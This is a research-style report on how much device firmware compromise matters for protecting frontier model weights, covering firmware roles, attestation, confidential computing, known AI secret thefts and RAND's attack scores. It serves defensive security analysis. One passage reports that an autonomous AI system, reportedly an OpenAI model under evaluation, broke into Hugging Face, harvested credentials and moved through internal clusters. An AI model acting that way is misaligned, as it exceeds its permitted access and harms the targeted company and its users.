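# How much device firmware compromise matters for protecting frontier model weights

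## Device firmware in an AI server and the path to the weights

Device firmware is software built into a hardware component, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or a network card. It runs on the component's own small processors instead of the server's main ones. The servers that train and run large AI models contain many such components, and the company operating a server usually cannot read or replace their firmware. These components also handle the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model cheaply and without its developer's limits. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

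Thieves can get to the weights without compromising firmware, by stealing an employee's password, recruiting an employee, or exploiting a bug in ordinary software. How much firmware compromise adds to these routes depends on what data each device can access and what an attacker must already control to compromise the device.

### The path of the weights

A frontier model's weights start out as terabytes of files on storage servers. RAND recommends encrypting stored weights even at its lowest security level, and at the next level it rules out moving them over unencrypted channels. If a developer follows this advice, the weights are always encrypted on its disks and its network.

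When a server loads the model, the files arrive at its network interface card (NIC), which moves data between the server and the network. The NIC writes them to host memory, the working memory of the server's main processor (CPU). It uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without involving the CPU. Software on the CPU then decrypts the weights and copies them over PCIe, the connection between a CPU and its plug-in devices, to an accelerator, usually a GPU. The accelerator does the model's arithmetic and holds the weights in its own memory while the model runs. A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange data over a dedicated link that NVIDIA, the main supplier, calls NVLink.

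So in an ordinary server the weights are unencrypted in host memory, on the PCIe connection, in accelerator memory and on NVLink. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this as the gap left by older methods, which encrypted data in storage and in motion but not in use. Confidential computing, a hardware mode explained later, closes part of the gap by encrypting host memory and PCIe traffic.

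Accelerator memory is harder to protect with encryption because a GPU has to compute on the actual numbers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, that code and data must end up as plaintext in the GPU's memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the memory of NVIDIA's H100 is unencrypted even in confidential mode, as is NVLink traffic between H100s, while the later B100 encrypts both. Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that Blackwell, the B100's generation, encrypts NVLink traffic, but they do not mention memory encryption. On the H100, at least, hardware protects weights inside the GPU by blocking outsiders from reading the memory, and the GPU's own firmware helps set up and run that barrier.

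### What the firmware does in each device

An NVIDIA GPU contains several small control processors alongside the ones that do arithmetic. One of them, the GPU System Processor (GSP), starts the chip and manages its resources. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, this work used to be done by the driver, the software through which an operating system controls a device. Gu and colleagues identified two others: a Foundation Security Processor, which starts earlier and checks the GSP's firmware, and a Secure Processor, which handles much of confidential mode. NVIDIA writes and signs all this firmware and keeps nearly all of it closed. The GSP's firmware ships with the driver, so a routine driver update also changes the firmware. The VBIOS, a separate piece of firmware, is stored on the card, and someone who controls the server can try to overwrite it.

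The GSP has direct access to GPU memory. On an H100 in confidential mode, Gu and colleagues logged 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP during the life of one virtual machine. In 453 of them, the GSP read GPU memory, encrypted the contents and passed them to the driver. In the other 3,941, it wrote data to GPU memory. A GPU can also read host memory by DMA. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a hardware unit, the IOMMU, restricts it to addresses opened by the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines.

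NIC firmware handles every packet that passes through the card, so it can copy, drop or add traffic, but it can't read packets that the CPU has already encrypted. It can also use DMA to reach any host memory the system has opened to the card. NVIDIA writes the firmware for its ConnectX cards, and the server's manufacturer can add its own settings. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists separate fingerprints for the two companies' configurations. Administrators usually install firmware updates from the host, the server's main operating system.

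A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own general-purpose processors and operating system. Cloud companies often use DPUs to keep customers apart. According to NVIDIA's *Initial Configuration*, in the default mode of its BlueField DPUs, all traffic between the host server and the network first passes through the DPU's processors, which can then set rules that let later packets take a faster path. The host has no network access until the DPU has loaded its rules. A stricter setting, Zero Trust mode, lets an operator stop the host from administering the DPU or overwriting its firmware, so an attacker who takes over the host does not automatically get the DPU. Taking over the DPU still gives an attacker control of the host's traffic. NVIDIA signs the DPU's software and publishes it in bundles, and installing a bundle updates the DPU's operating system and, by default, its network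 card firmware.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board that lets technicians manage the machine remotely. It has its own memory and network connection. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a technician who logs in to the BMC can open a virtual desktop on the server, cut the power, replace the server's start-up firmware, and update the firmware of GPUs and other devices. They warn that such access in the wrong hands could be "catastrophic". The BMC's firmware usually comes from the maker of the server board, and administrators update it over the management network or from the host. A BMC can take control of the host, so an attacker who controls it does not need it to read accelerator memory directly. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs give the BMC only basic health readings.

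### The steps of a theft

RAND describes an attacker's task as reaching the weights, gaining access to them and exfiltrating them. The table compares the four devices on these steps. Its entries are inferences from what each device can access, and they assume that an attacker already controls the device's firmware.

| Device | Reach the system | Gain access to the weights | Get the weights out |
|---|---|---|---|
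| GPU | No; it has no outside network connection of its own | Yes, from accelerator memory | Only with help from the host or a network device |
| NIC | Yes; it receives packets from the network | Only from host memory open to the card, or from unencrypted traffic | Yes; it can send packets without the host's software |
| DPU | Yes; it faces the network and has its own management access | Only from host memory open to the card, or from unencrypted traffic | Yes; it can also hide traffic from monitoring on the host |
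| BMC | Yes, for an attacker who gets onto the management network | Indirectly, by taking control of the host | Yes, over its own link, but slowly |

The GPU is the most valuable target and the most isolated. An attacker who controls its firmware can read the weights, but still needs a way to reach the GPU and a way to send the weights out. Network devices are well placed for getting in and for sending data out. They are of little use for reading the weights if the weights cross the network encrypted and the IOMMU restricts the network card to a small region of memory.

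The last step is slow because the files are large. Sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes about two and a quarter hours, and a thief trying to evade network monitoring would have to send it far more slowly.

The middle step often needs no firmware attack. Gu and colleagues point out that when confidential mode is off, administrators on the host can freely read and change the GPU's memory. An attacker with host control, meaning full administrative control of the server's main operating system, therefore already has the weights. Hostile firmware could still offer that attacker concealment or persistence (control that survives a restart, a reinstallation or a clean-up).

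### Signing, roots of trust, attestation and confidential computing

Manufacturers sign firmware to stop others from replacing it. The manufacturer computes a cryptographic signature over the firmware file with a private key. The device checks the signature with the matching public key and runs the file only if the check succeeds. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that NVIDIA's GPUs also block changes to firmware between loading and the next reset. A valid signature is evidence of who issued the file, but genuine firmware with a serious bug also passes the check. This makes a rollback attack possible, in which someone installs an old, validly signed version whose flaws are public. ConnectX-8 cards carry a security version number and a minimum acceptable version number, which are the usual means of blocking rollback.

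Every signature check relies on earlier code to carry it out correctly, and the hardware and first code in this chain are the root of trust. In a BlueField DPU, the first code sits in read-only memory, and a fingerprint of the public key is burned into fuses on the chip. The first code compares the key with the fingerprint, uses the key to check the next piece of software, and passes control to it. That piece then checks the one after. A GPU starts up in a similar way, and some servers add an external security chip so that two separate parts verify the GPU's earliest firmware. Neither the operator nor an attacker on the host can rewrite code in read-only memory, so any error in that code is permanent.

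Attestation is a device's signed report of the firmware and configuration it started with. At manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU. During start-up, the GPU computes hashes of its firmware and settings (short fingerprints that change with any change to the file) and signs a report containing them with a key that descends from the burned-in one. Gu and colleagues traced the rest of the procedure. Software on the server checks the signature and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the certificates are still valid. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of correct values and compares them with the report's 64 records. ConnectX-8 cards produce a comparable report, which also shows whether anyone has activated special debugging access. Because the hashes describe what the device loaded, they will still match NVIDIA's list if an attacker later exploits a bug in genuine firmware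 while it runs.

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data secret from the server's own operating system while the data is in use. The CPU encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine with a key that the hypervisor never holds. The GPU blocks the host from reading a protected region of its memory, and data is encrypted when it moves between the CPU and GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Blackwell GPUs this protection covers the weights on the CPU, over PCIe, in GPU memory and on NVLink. Gu and colleagues tested the protection on an H100 by reading all of the 16-megabyte window through which a host sees the GPU's control registers. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values, whose purpose NVIDIA has not documented.

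Confidential mode makes a firmware attack more valuable, because controlling the host is no longer enough to get the weights, and their secrecy now depends partly on the CPU and GPU firmware. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting frontier models against states, object that memory isolation on Blackwell depends on the CPU's protected environment and is not under the accelerator's control. An attacker who breaks into the protected virtual machine still gets the weights without touching GPU firmware.

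### How firmware becomes hostile

An attacker with host control can send a device malformed commands to trigger a bug in its firmware. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that pass between NVIDIA's driver and the GSP, so the attacker has many possible targets. Firmware signing does not prevent this attack, because it changes how the firmware behaves without altering the signed file. A compromise of the GSP should not survive a GPU restart, because the driver supplies a fresh copy of the firmware each time the GPU starts. To persist, the attacker would have to keep control of the host and repeat the attack, or find a flaw in firmware that the device stores permanently.

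Bugs that an attacker can exploit over the network are more dangerous to a well-guarded server, because the attacker doesn't need to control the host first. NICs, DPUs and BMCs all process data from outside, and a NIC or DPU does so before any software on the host handles it. A single malformed packet could in principle compromise the device. The attacker still has to get packets to the device, which is difficult if the BMC is on a separate management network or the NIC connects only to other machines inside the data centre. GPUs are exposed in this way only through software that passes outside data to them.

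A third possibility is a malicious update with a valid signature. An attacker could steal the manufacturer's signing key, or a government could compel the company or one of its employees to sign. Every device that trusts the key would accept the update, although the attacker would still have to deliver it through the manufacturer's normal updates or through access to the server. Attestation gives some protection against a stolen key, because the firmware's hash would be missing from the manufacturer's list of correct values and an operator who checks reports against the list would notice. It gives less protection against a coerced manufacturer, which could add the hash to the list.

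Finally, someone can tamper with a device before the customer receives it, in the factory, in a warehouse or in transit. RAND lists the equipment an organisation uses as a supply chain attack vector. Signature checks and attestation should expose altered firmware on a genuine chip. They are much weaker against an extra component soldered to the board, because no other part measures its code, and against a change to the root of trust, because every later check depends on it.

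### Grades of attacker and of security

Finding a bug in a driver's commands and coercing a chip manufacturer require very different resources. To compare such threats, RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an operation. The table condenses the definitions as reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

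| Category | Comparable to | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | $1,000 | No existing infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less money and skill but real access |
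| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, for a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

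Each category includes the abilities of those below it. The top two differ partly in frequency. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers the few operations they care about most. States can also do more than the budgets suggest because, as RAND notes, a state that has already paid to develop an attack can reuse it at little extra cost.

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five categories. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts, SL2 most professional opportunistic efforts, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading states. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one. For each level it lists the measures it estimates are the minimum needed. It warns that extra spending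 against one kind of attack does not make up for neglecting another, since either can give an attacker the weights.

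## How model weights and AI secrets have been stolen so far

Since 2022, thieves have taken model weights, chip designs, source code and passwords from AI companies. In the publicly known cases, they used access they already had, stolen credentials, or flaws in ordinary software. No published account mentions device firmware as part of the attack. That is only weak evidence that firmware attacks are rare, because a victim would struggle to notice one.

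### Leaked weights

The best-known leak of a leading model's weights happened in early 2023, when Meta was giving the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them. About a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Anyone could then copy the files, and Meta could not recall them.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to a model-sharing site, and people who tried it found that it came close to GPT-4. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. RAND cites this leak and one other as "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which one of the best models of its time left its developer's control permanently.

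Both companies had given copies to outsiders, who could put them on any machine, so neither leak required a break-in. The leaks are therefore poor evidence about how a thief would get weights kept on a developer's own servers. There appears to be no public report of anyone copying a closed frontier model from such servers.

### Designs, code and credentials

The fullest account of a theft of AI secrets comes from a criminal trial. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that between about May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then began founding another. In December 2023, less than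 two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit China's government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that there was no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. The theft counts stood, and Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the sentence as one day short of a year in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding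 is appealing. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) reports that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to Ding.

This was an OC3 theft on RAND's scale, carried out by an insider with real access and no proven state backing. Ding took no weights. The documents he took described Google's own AI accelerators (its Tensor Processing Units), its GPU systems, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed for those supercomputers. They could help someone look for flaws in the devices' firmware, but Ding instead told potential investors that a new company could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

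The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an outside hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

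This kind of know-how is far easier to steal than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, while a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers. A valuable idea can also fit in a few pages, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes. This may largely explain why know-how is so prominent among the known thefts.

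Several thefts in 2026 came through suppliers. In May, attackers planted malicious code in TanStack, a set of open-source packages that many developers use in their software. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware ran on two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from source code repositories that those employees could access. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property. In March, one of the company's automated workflows had downloaded a tampered copy of another library, Axios, in an attack that The Hacker News (2026) attributes to UNC1069, a North Korean group. OpenAI had then begun introducing settings that would have blocked the TanStack download, but the two employees' devices did not have them yet.

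The repositories in the May attack also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, which prove that an app comes from the company. OpenAI found no malicious software bearing its signature, but it replaced the certificates anyway. Firmware signing depends on the same kind of secret. The attack shows that malware on an employee's computer can reach systems that hold signing material. It is not evidence that anyone has stolen a firmware key, and a chip manufacturer may guard its firmware keys much more closely than a software company guards its app certificates. Hackers stole files from the chip manufacturer NVIDIA in 2022, a case discussed later.

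The same campaign hit Mistral. The criminal group behind it, TeamPCP, offered to sell about 450 of the company's code repositories for roughly $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group claimed to have about five gigabytes of code for training, fine-tuning, testing and delivering models. The Hacker News reports that Mistral acknowledged one affected developer device and tampered versions of its developer packages, but saw no evidence that its infrastructure had been breached. GajShield, a security vendor, adds that Mistral confirmed that a code management system had been compromised but said its research environments were safe. Even if TeamPCP's claim was accurate, five gigabytes is far too little to contain a frontier model's weights.

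Companies also leak secrets by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publicly exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents because its content system published uploaded files by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. That month it also released 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

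### Attacks on the servers that run AI work

In two other attacks, intruders ran their own code on servers that handle AI data or models, which brought them closer to the access needed to steal weights.

In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign against Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work over many machines. Ray accepted jobs without requiring a password, because its maker, Anyscale, expected customers to keep it on closed networks. Some customers left it open to the internet, and attackers used their servers mainly to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo traced the activity back seven months. The servers also held passwords, access tokens and AI models that the attackers could have copied, but Oligo did not report the theft of a frontier model.

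The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others, went further into internal systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder submitted a malicious dataset in July 2026, and two flaws in the company's dataset-processing software let code hidden in it run on a worker machine. The intruder then gained control of the machine itself, collected credentials for the company's cloud systems, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

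The intruder was an autonomous AI system. OpenAI later said its models had carried out the attack during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

For weight theft, the important step is from the worker process to the whole machine, because it gives the intruder control of the host. On a frontier lab's model servers with confidential mode off, an intruder who controlled the host could read the weights without a firmware exploit.

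### Use without theft

Some intruders only want to use a model, not copy it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, a handful of people in a private Discord chat were using the model on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online address from details of Anthropic's past practice that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. In SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, an Anthropic spokesperson says the breach stayed within the supplier's systems and did not affect Anthropic's.

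The group could send the model prompts, and nobody has reported that it obtained the weights. The difference matters because Anthropic can close an account, but a developer cannot take back a copied file. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got in, China must have too, but he offered no evidence. He was more convincing when he said that a leak was close to inevitable because 40 companies were involved and thousands of people probably had access.

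### Distillation as a substitute

In distillation, an imitator sends a model a very large number of questions, records the replies, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The replies serve as worked examples, which saves the imitator much of the cost of creating good training data. The imitator still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. The resulting model has different weights and approximates the original, picking up the abilities that show in the recorded answers.

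Developers try to prevent this by limiting how much each customer can ask, so an imitator spreads the questions over many accounts. Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts this way, in violation of its terms, according to the OECD entry. In September 2026 three US security agencies claimed that six companies based in China had run large campaigns against Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that developers may be able to stop direct campaigns fairly simply, but that an imitator can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, in which case the developer would see only normal customers.

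Martindale reports that China answered by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. The warning concerned possible restrictions, so it doesn't show whether the six companies did what the agencies allege. The accusers have an interest in the matter, since the AI companies compete with the accused and the US government is a rival of China's. The AI companies also hold the account records, so outsiders have little to check the accusations against.

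If the accusations are accurate, distillation weakens one motive for stealing weights. A company that wants a cheap competitor to Claude can get part of the way there by collecting Claude's answers through ordinary customer accounts, with little risk of arrest and no need for a firmware exploit. Distillation is less useful to an attacker who wants the exact model, for instance to study its weaknesses or to run it at full strength without the developer's monitoring. It also can't copy a model that a developer keeps for internal work, because outsiders can't get its answers to train on. They would have to steal the weights or train an equal model themselves.

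### How intruders get into companies in general

There are too few AI cases to give reliable percentages. The telecommunications company Verizon and Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates intrusions for clients, each publish an annual report covering far more breaches, though in all kinds of organisations.

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries (Security Point Break, 2026), dating from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigation during 2025. In the table, the shares for Mandiant's smaller categories come from SecurityWeek, and those for cloud intrusions come from a SecurityWeek article reposted by Fixed Intel. A dash marks routes without a separate figure.

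| How the intruder got in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaws | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Deception by phone | – | 11% | 23% |
| Deception by email | – | 6% | 15% |
| Insiders | – | – | 14% |
| A compromised third party | – | – | 17% |
| Access gained in an earlier intrusion | – | 10% | – |

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) adds that third parties, such as suppliers, played a part in 48% of breaches. These breaches overlap with the routes in the table, since an intruder may use a stolen password to enter through a supplier. The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31% in a year, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in Verizon's series. The share that began with stolen credentials fell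 partly because Verizon now counts certain kinds of deception separately.

The cloud column is probably the closest match for an AI developer that rents its servers. Deception, stolen credentials and insiders account for 68% of cases in that column, and software flaws for only 6%. The table has no row for firmware. Investigators would presumably count an exploited firmware bug as a software flaw and a hostile update from a manufacturer as a third-party compromise, so the figures don't rule out some firmware attacks, but they do show that most intruders get in by other means.

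These are averages over many ordinary victims and criminals. Of the groups Mandiant tracked in 2025, 41% were after money and 16% were engaged in espionage. The averages are a poor guide to what a state would do if it wanted one particular model, because it couldn't switch to an easier target the way a criminal can when a company is well defended.

### Thefts that nobody reports

The cases that become public are a biased sample. LLaMA and miqu came to light because the leakers posted the files publicly. A government that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The public learned of the intrusion into OpenAI's forum from a newspaper more than a year after it happened.

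Skilled intruders also stay hidden for longer. Half of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 cases were discovered within 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives intruders lasting access to a network, averaged 393 days. Many companies keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, the record of how it got in is gone. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Mandiant's percentages cover only investigations that identified the entry route, so the table above is most likely to leave out the best-hidden intrusions.

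Mandiant found that long-term intruders favour equipment that can't run standard security software, such as hypervisors and devices at the edge of a network. The processors inside a GPU or network card are similarly hard to monitor, because that software works through the server's operating system, which can't directly observe what those processors are doing. Attestation also misses attacks that exploit bugs in genuine firmware, so a victim whose weights were stolen this way could find only later traces, such as unusual network traffic, or nothing at all.

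The lack of reported cases is still some evidence, because investigators have found state-made firmware implants in other kinds of device, which shows that detection is difficult but possible. The known cases show fairly clearly that attackers up to OC3, including insiders, criminals and hobbyists, have got what they wanted by simpler means. Public cases are almost no guide to the top state operations. RAND's researchers met the same difficulty when they looked for a real example of each attack method on their list. For a few advanced methods used by states, they found no public example and relied on several experts who testified that such attacks had taken place.

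## What security experts estimate attackers can do

Recorded thefts show little about what the most capable states can do, so the next best evidence is the judgement of people who work in security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that defines OC1 to OC5, gathers such judgements. It lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could help an attacker steal weights, and estimates how likely each category of attacker would be to succeed with each one. None of the vectors is specifically about device firmware, but several are broad enough to include it.

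### How RAND made its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior information security staff. Six were government national security personnel, six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND does not list hardware or firmware specialists as a group, though some of the 32 may have had that background.

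The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls and bypassing them. The other five are AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees.

The experts first estimated the feasibility of attack vectors on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops for discussing the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each published score is what RAND describes as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, rounded to a whole number, rather than a mean.

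This procedure may overstate how much the experts agreed. People who see a tentative score tend to stay close to it, and an expert who did not comment on a score left it unchanged. RAND also disregarded estimates that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a category of attacker could not do something its members had already done several times. That is sensible, but it can only raise scores, because a lack of known attacks can't disprove a claim that an attack is feasible.

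### What a score means

A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The probability is for a single operation against an average technology company with widely available protections, roughly equivalent to SL1. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. Categories such as OC3 contain very different attackers, so each score is for the attacker in the category who is best at that attack.

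An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. Running code on a machine that leads towards the weights would count, but not on a random employee's device with no useful permissions. The score combines the chances that the target has the weakness, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to accept the cost and risk. It also accounts for the attacker's ability to carry out any attacks that have to come first, so multiplying the scores of several steps would count some difficulties twice and would not give the probability of a complete theft.

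A frontier developer is probably better protected than the average technology company, so most of these attacks should be harder against one than the scores suggest.

### Where firmware fits in the list

An unknown bug in a GPU's firmware would be a zero-day, a vulnerability that the vendor and the wider security community do not know of or have not fixed. RAND lists two attack vectors involving zero-days. The first is finding or buying individual zero-days, which sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so an OC2 attacker with a budget of $10,000 could afford only the cheapest. The second is access to zero-days at scale, which a state can get by requiring researchers to report flaws to it, as Chinese law does. RAND treats this as a separate threat because an attacker with 50 zero-days can get through layers of defence that would stop an attacker with two. RAND's examples of zero-days involve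 phones, personal computers, browsers and routers, but no AI accelerators.

Two of the AI-specific vectors involve the hardware and software used for machine learning (ML). In the first, the attacker exploits existing flaws. RAND's examples include LeftoverLocals, a GPU vulnerability disclosed in January 2024 that let a malicious program on the same system extract private GPU memory, possibly including weights. RAND also warns that AI developers depend on unaudited firmware and that researchers keep reporting serious flaws in GPU drivers. In the second, the attacker compromises the ML supply chain. RAND's description of this vector includes GPU hardware, but all its examples are attacks on software, such as a tampered package for the PyTorch framework.

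The broadest relevant attack vector is the services and equipment an organisation uses, including GPUs, the code embedded in chips, printers, chat software and the wiring in the walls. One of RAND's examples is a set of firmware vulnerabilities that endangered millions of data-centre servers and were discovered through a breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte. In another, attackers stole customers' financial data from the US retailer Target in an attack that began with its heating and ventilation supplier.

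Four narrower vectors describe things an attacker might have to do to get past the protections on a modern accelerator:

- **Code vulnerabilities in the access control system.** RAND uses "access control" loosely, for any component that keeps unauthorised people away from data. The GPU firmware that helps run confidential mode would qualify.
- **Access to secret material.** RAND's description of this vector mentions keys for signing firmware, and it considers the attack likely to be available only to very well-resourced attackers.
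- **Intentional backdoors in the access control system.** A manufacturer that weakened its own signature checks under government pressure would be an example.
- **Penetration of physical hardware security.** The attacker gets hold of a protected chip and drills into it, fires a laser at it, or disturbs its clock so that it skips instructions. If the chip skipped the instruction that checks a signature, it might load altered firmware.

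The table compares these vectors with some ordinary ways of breaking in. The scores come from Nevo and colleagues, and the second column is inferred from RAND's descriptions.

| Attack vector | Firmware attack it could include | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving employees) | – | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | – | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
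| Flaws the target has not patched, though a patch exists | Old firmware with known bugs | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | – | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | Unknown bug in GPU or network card firmware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | Several such bugs used together | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in ML hardware and software | Bug in GPU firmware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
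| Deliberate compromise of the ML supply chain | Tampered GPU | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Services and equipment | Tampered device or malicious update | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Code vulnerabilities in access control | Bug in the firmware behind confidential mode | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Access to secret material | Stolen firmware-signing key | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Intentional backdoors in access control | Weakness added by the manufacturer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
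| Penetration of physical hardware security | Forcing a chip to skip a signature check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Amateurs and lone professionals do best with deception, exposed credentials and unpatched software. From OC3 upwards, most of the broad vectors that could include firmware score about as high as these methods. But an attacker can succeed at a broad vector by using the easiest method it contains, and tampering with a software update is much easier than tampering with a GPU. The score of 4 for OC3 on services and equipment is therefore closer to an upper limit for firmware than an estimate.

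The table also can't rank the ordinary routes and broad vectors for OC5, the most capable states, because they all score 5. An attack that works 81% of the time gets the same score as one that works 99% of the time.

The four narrow vectors are more informative. From OC3 upwards, they all score lower than every ordinary method in the table. For an OC4 attacker, for example, they score 2 or 3, while bribery scores 4 and the other ordinary methods score 5. The narrow vectors are imperfect stand-ins for firmware attacks, since access to secret material also includes stealing a web certificate authority's key. But their scores suggest that the experts thought well-protected components were harder to attack than employees, even for states.

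### From scores to security levels

RAND used the scores as a starting point for assigning defences to security levels. It initially placed the defences against each vector at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that vector. Social engineering scores 3 for OC1, so this rule places defences against it at SL1. Individual zero-days score 2 for OC2, so defences against them go at SL2. Stolen signing keys first score above 1 for OC3, and penetration of hardware security for OC4, so the defences against these go at SL3 and SL4 respectively.

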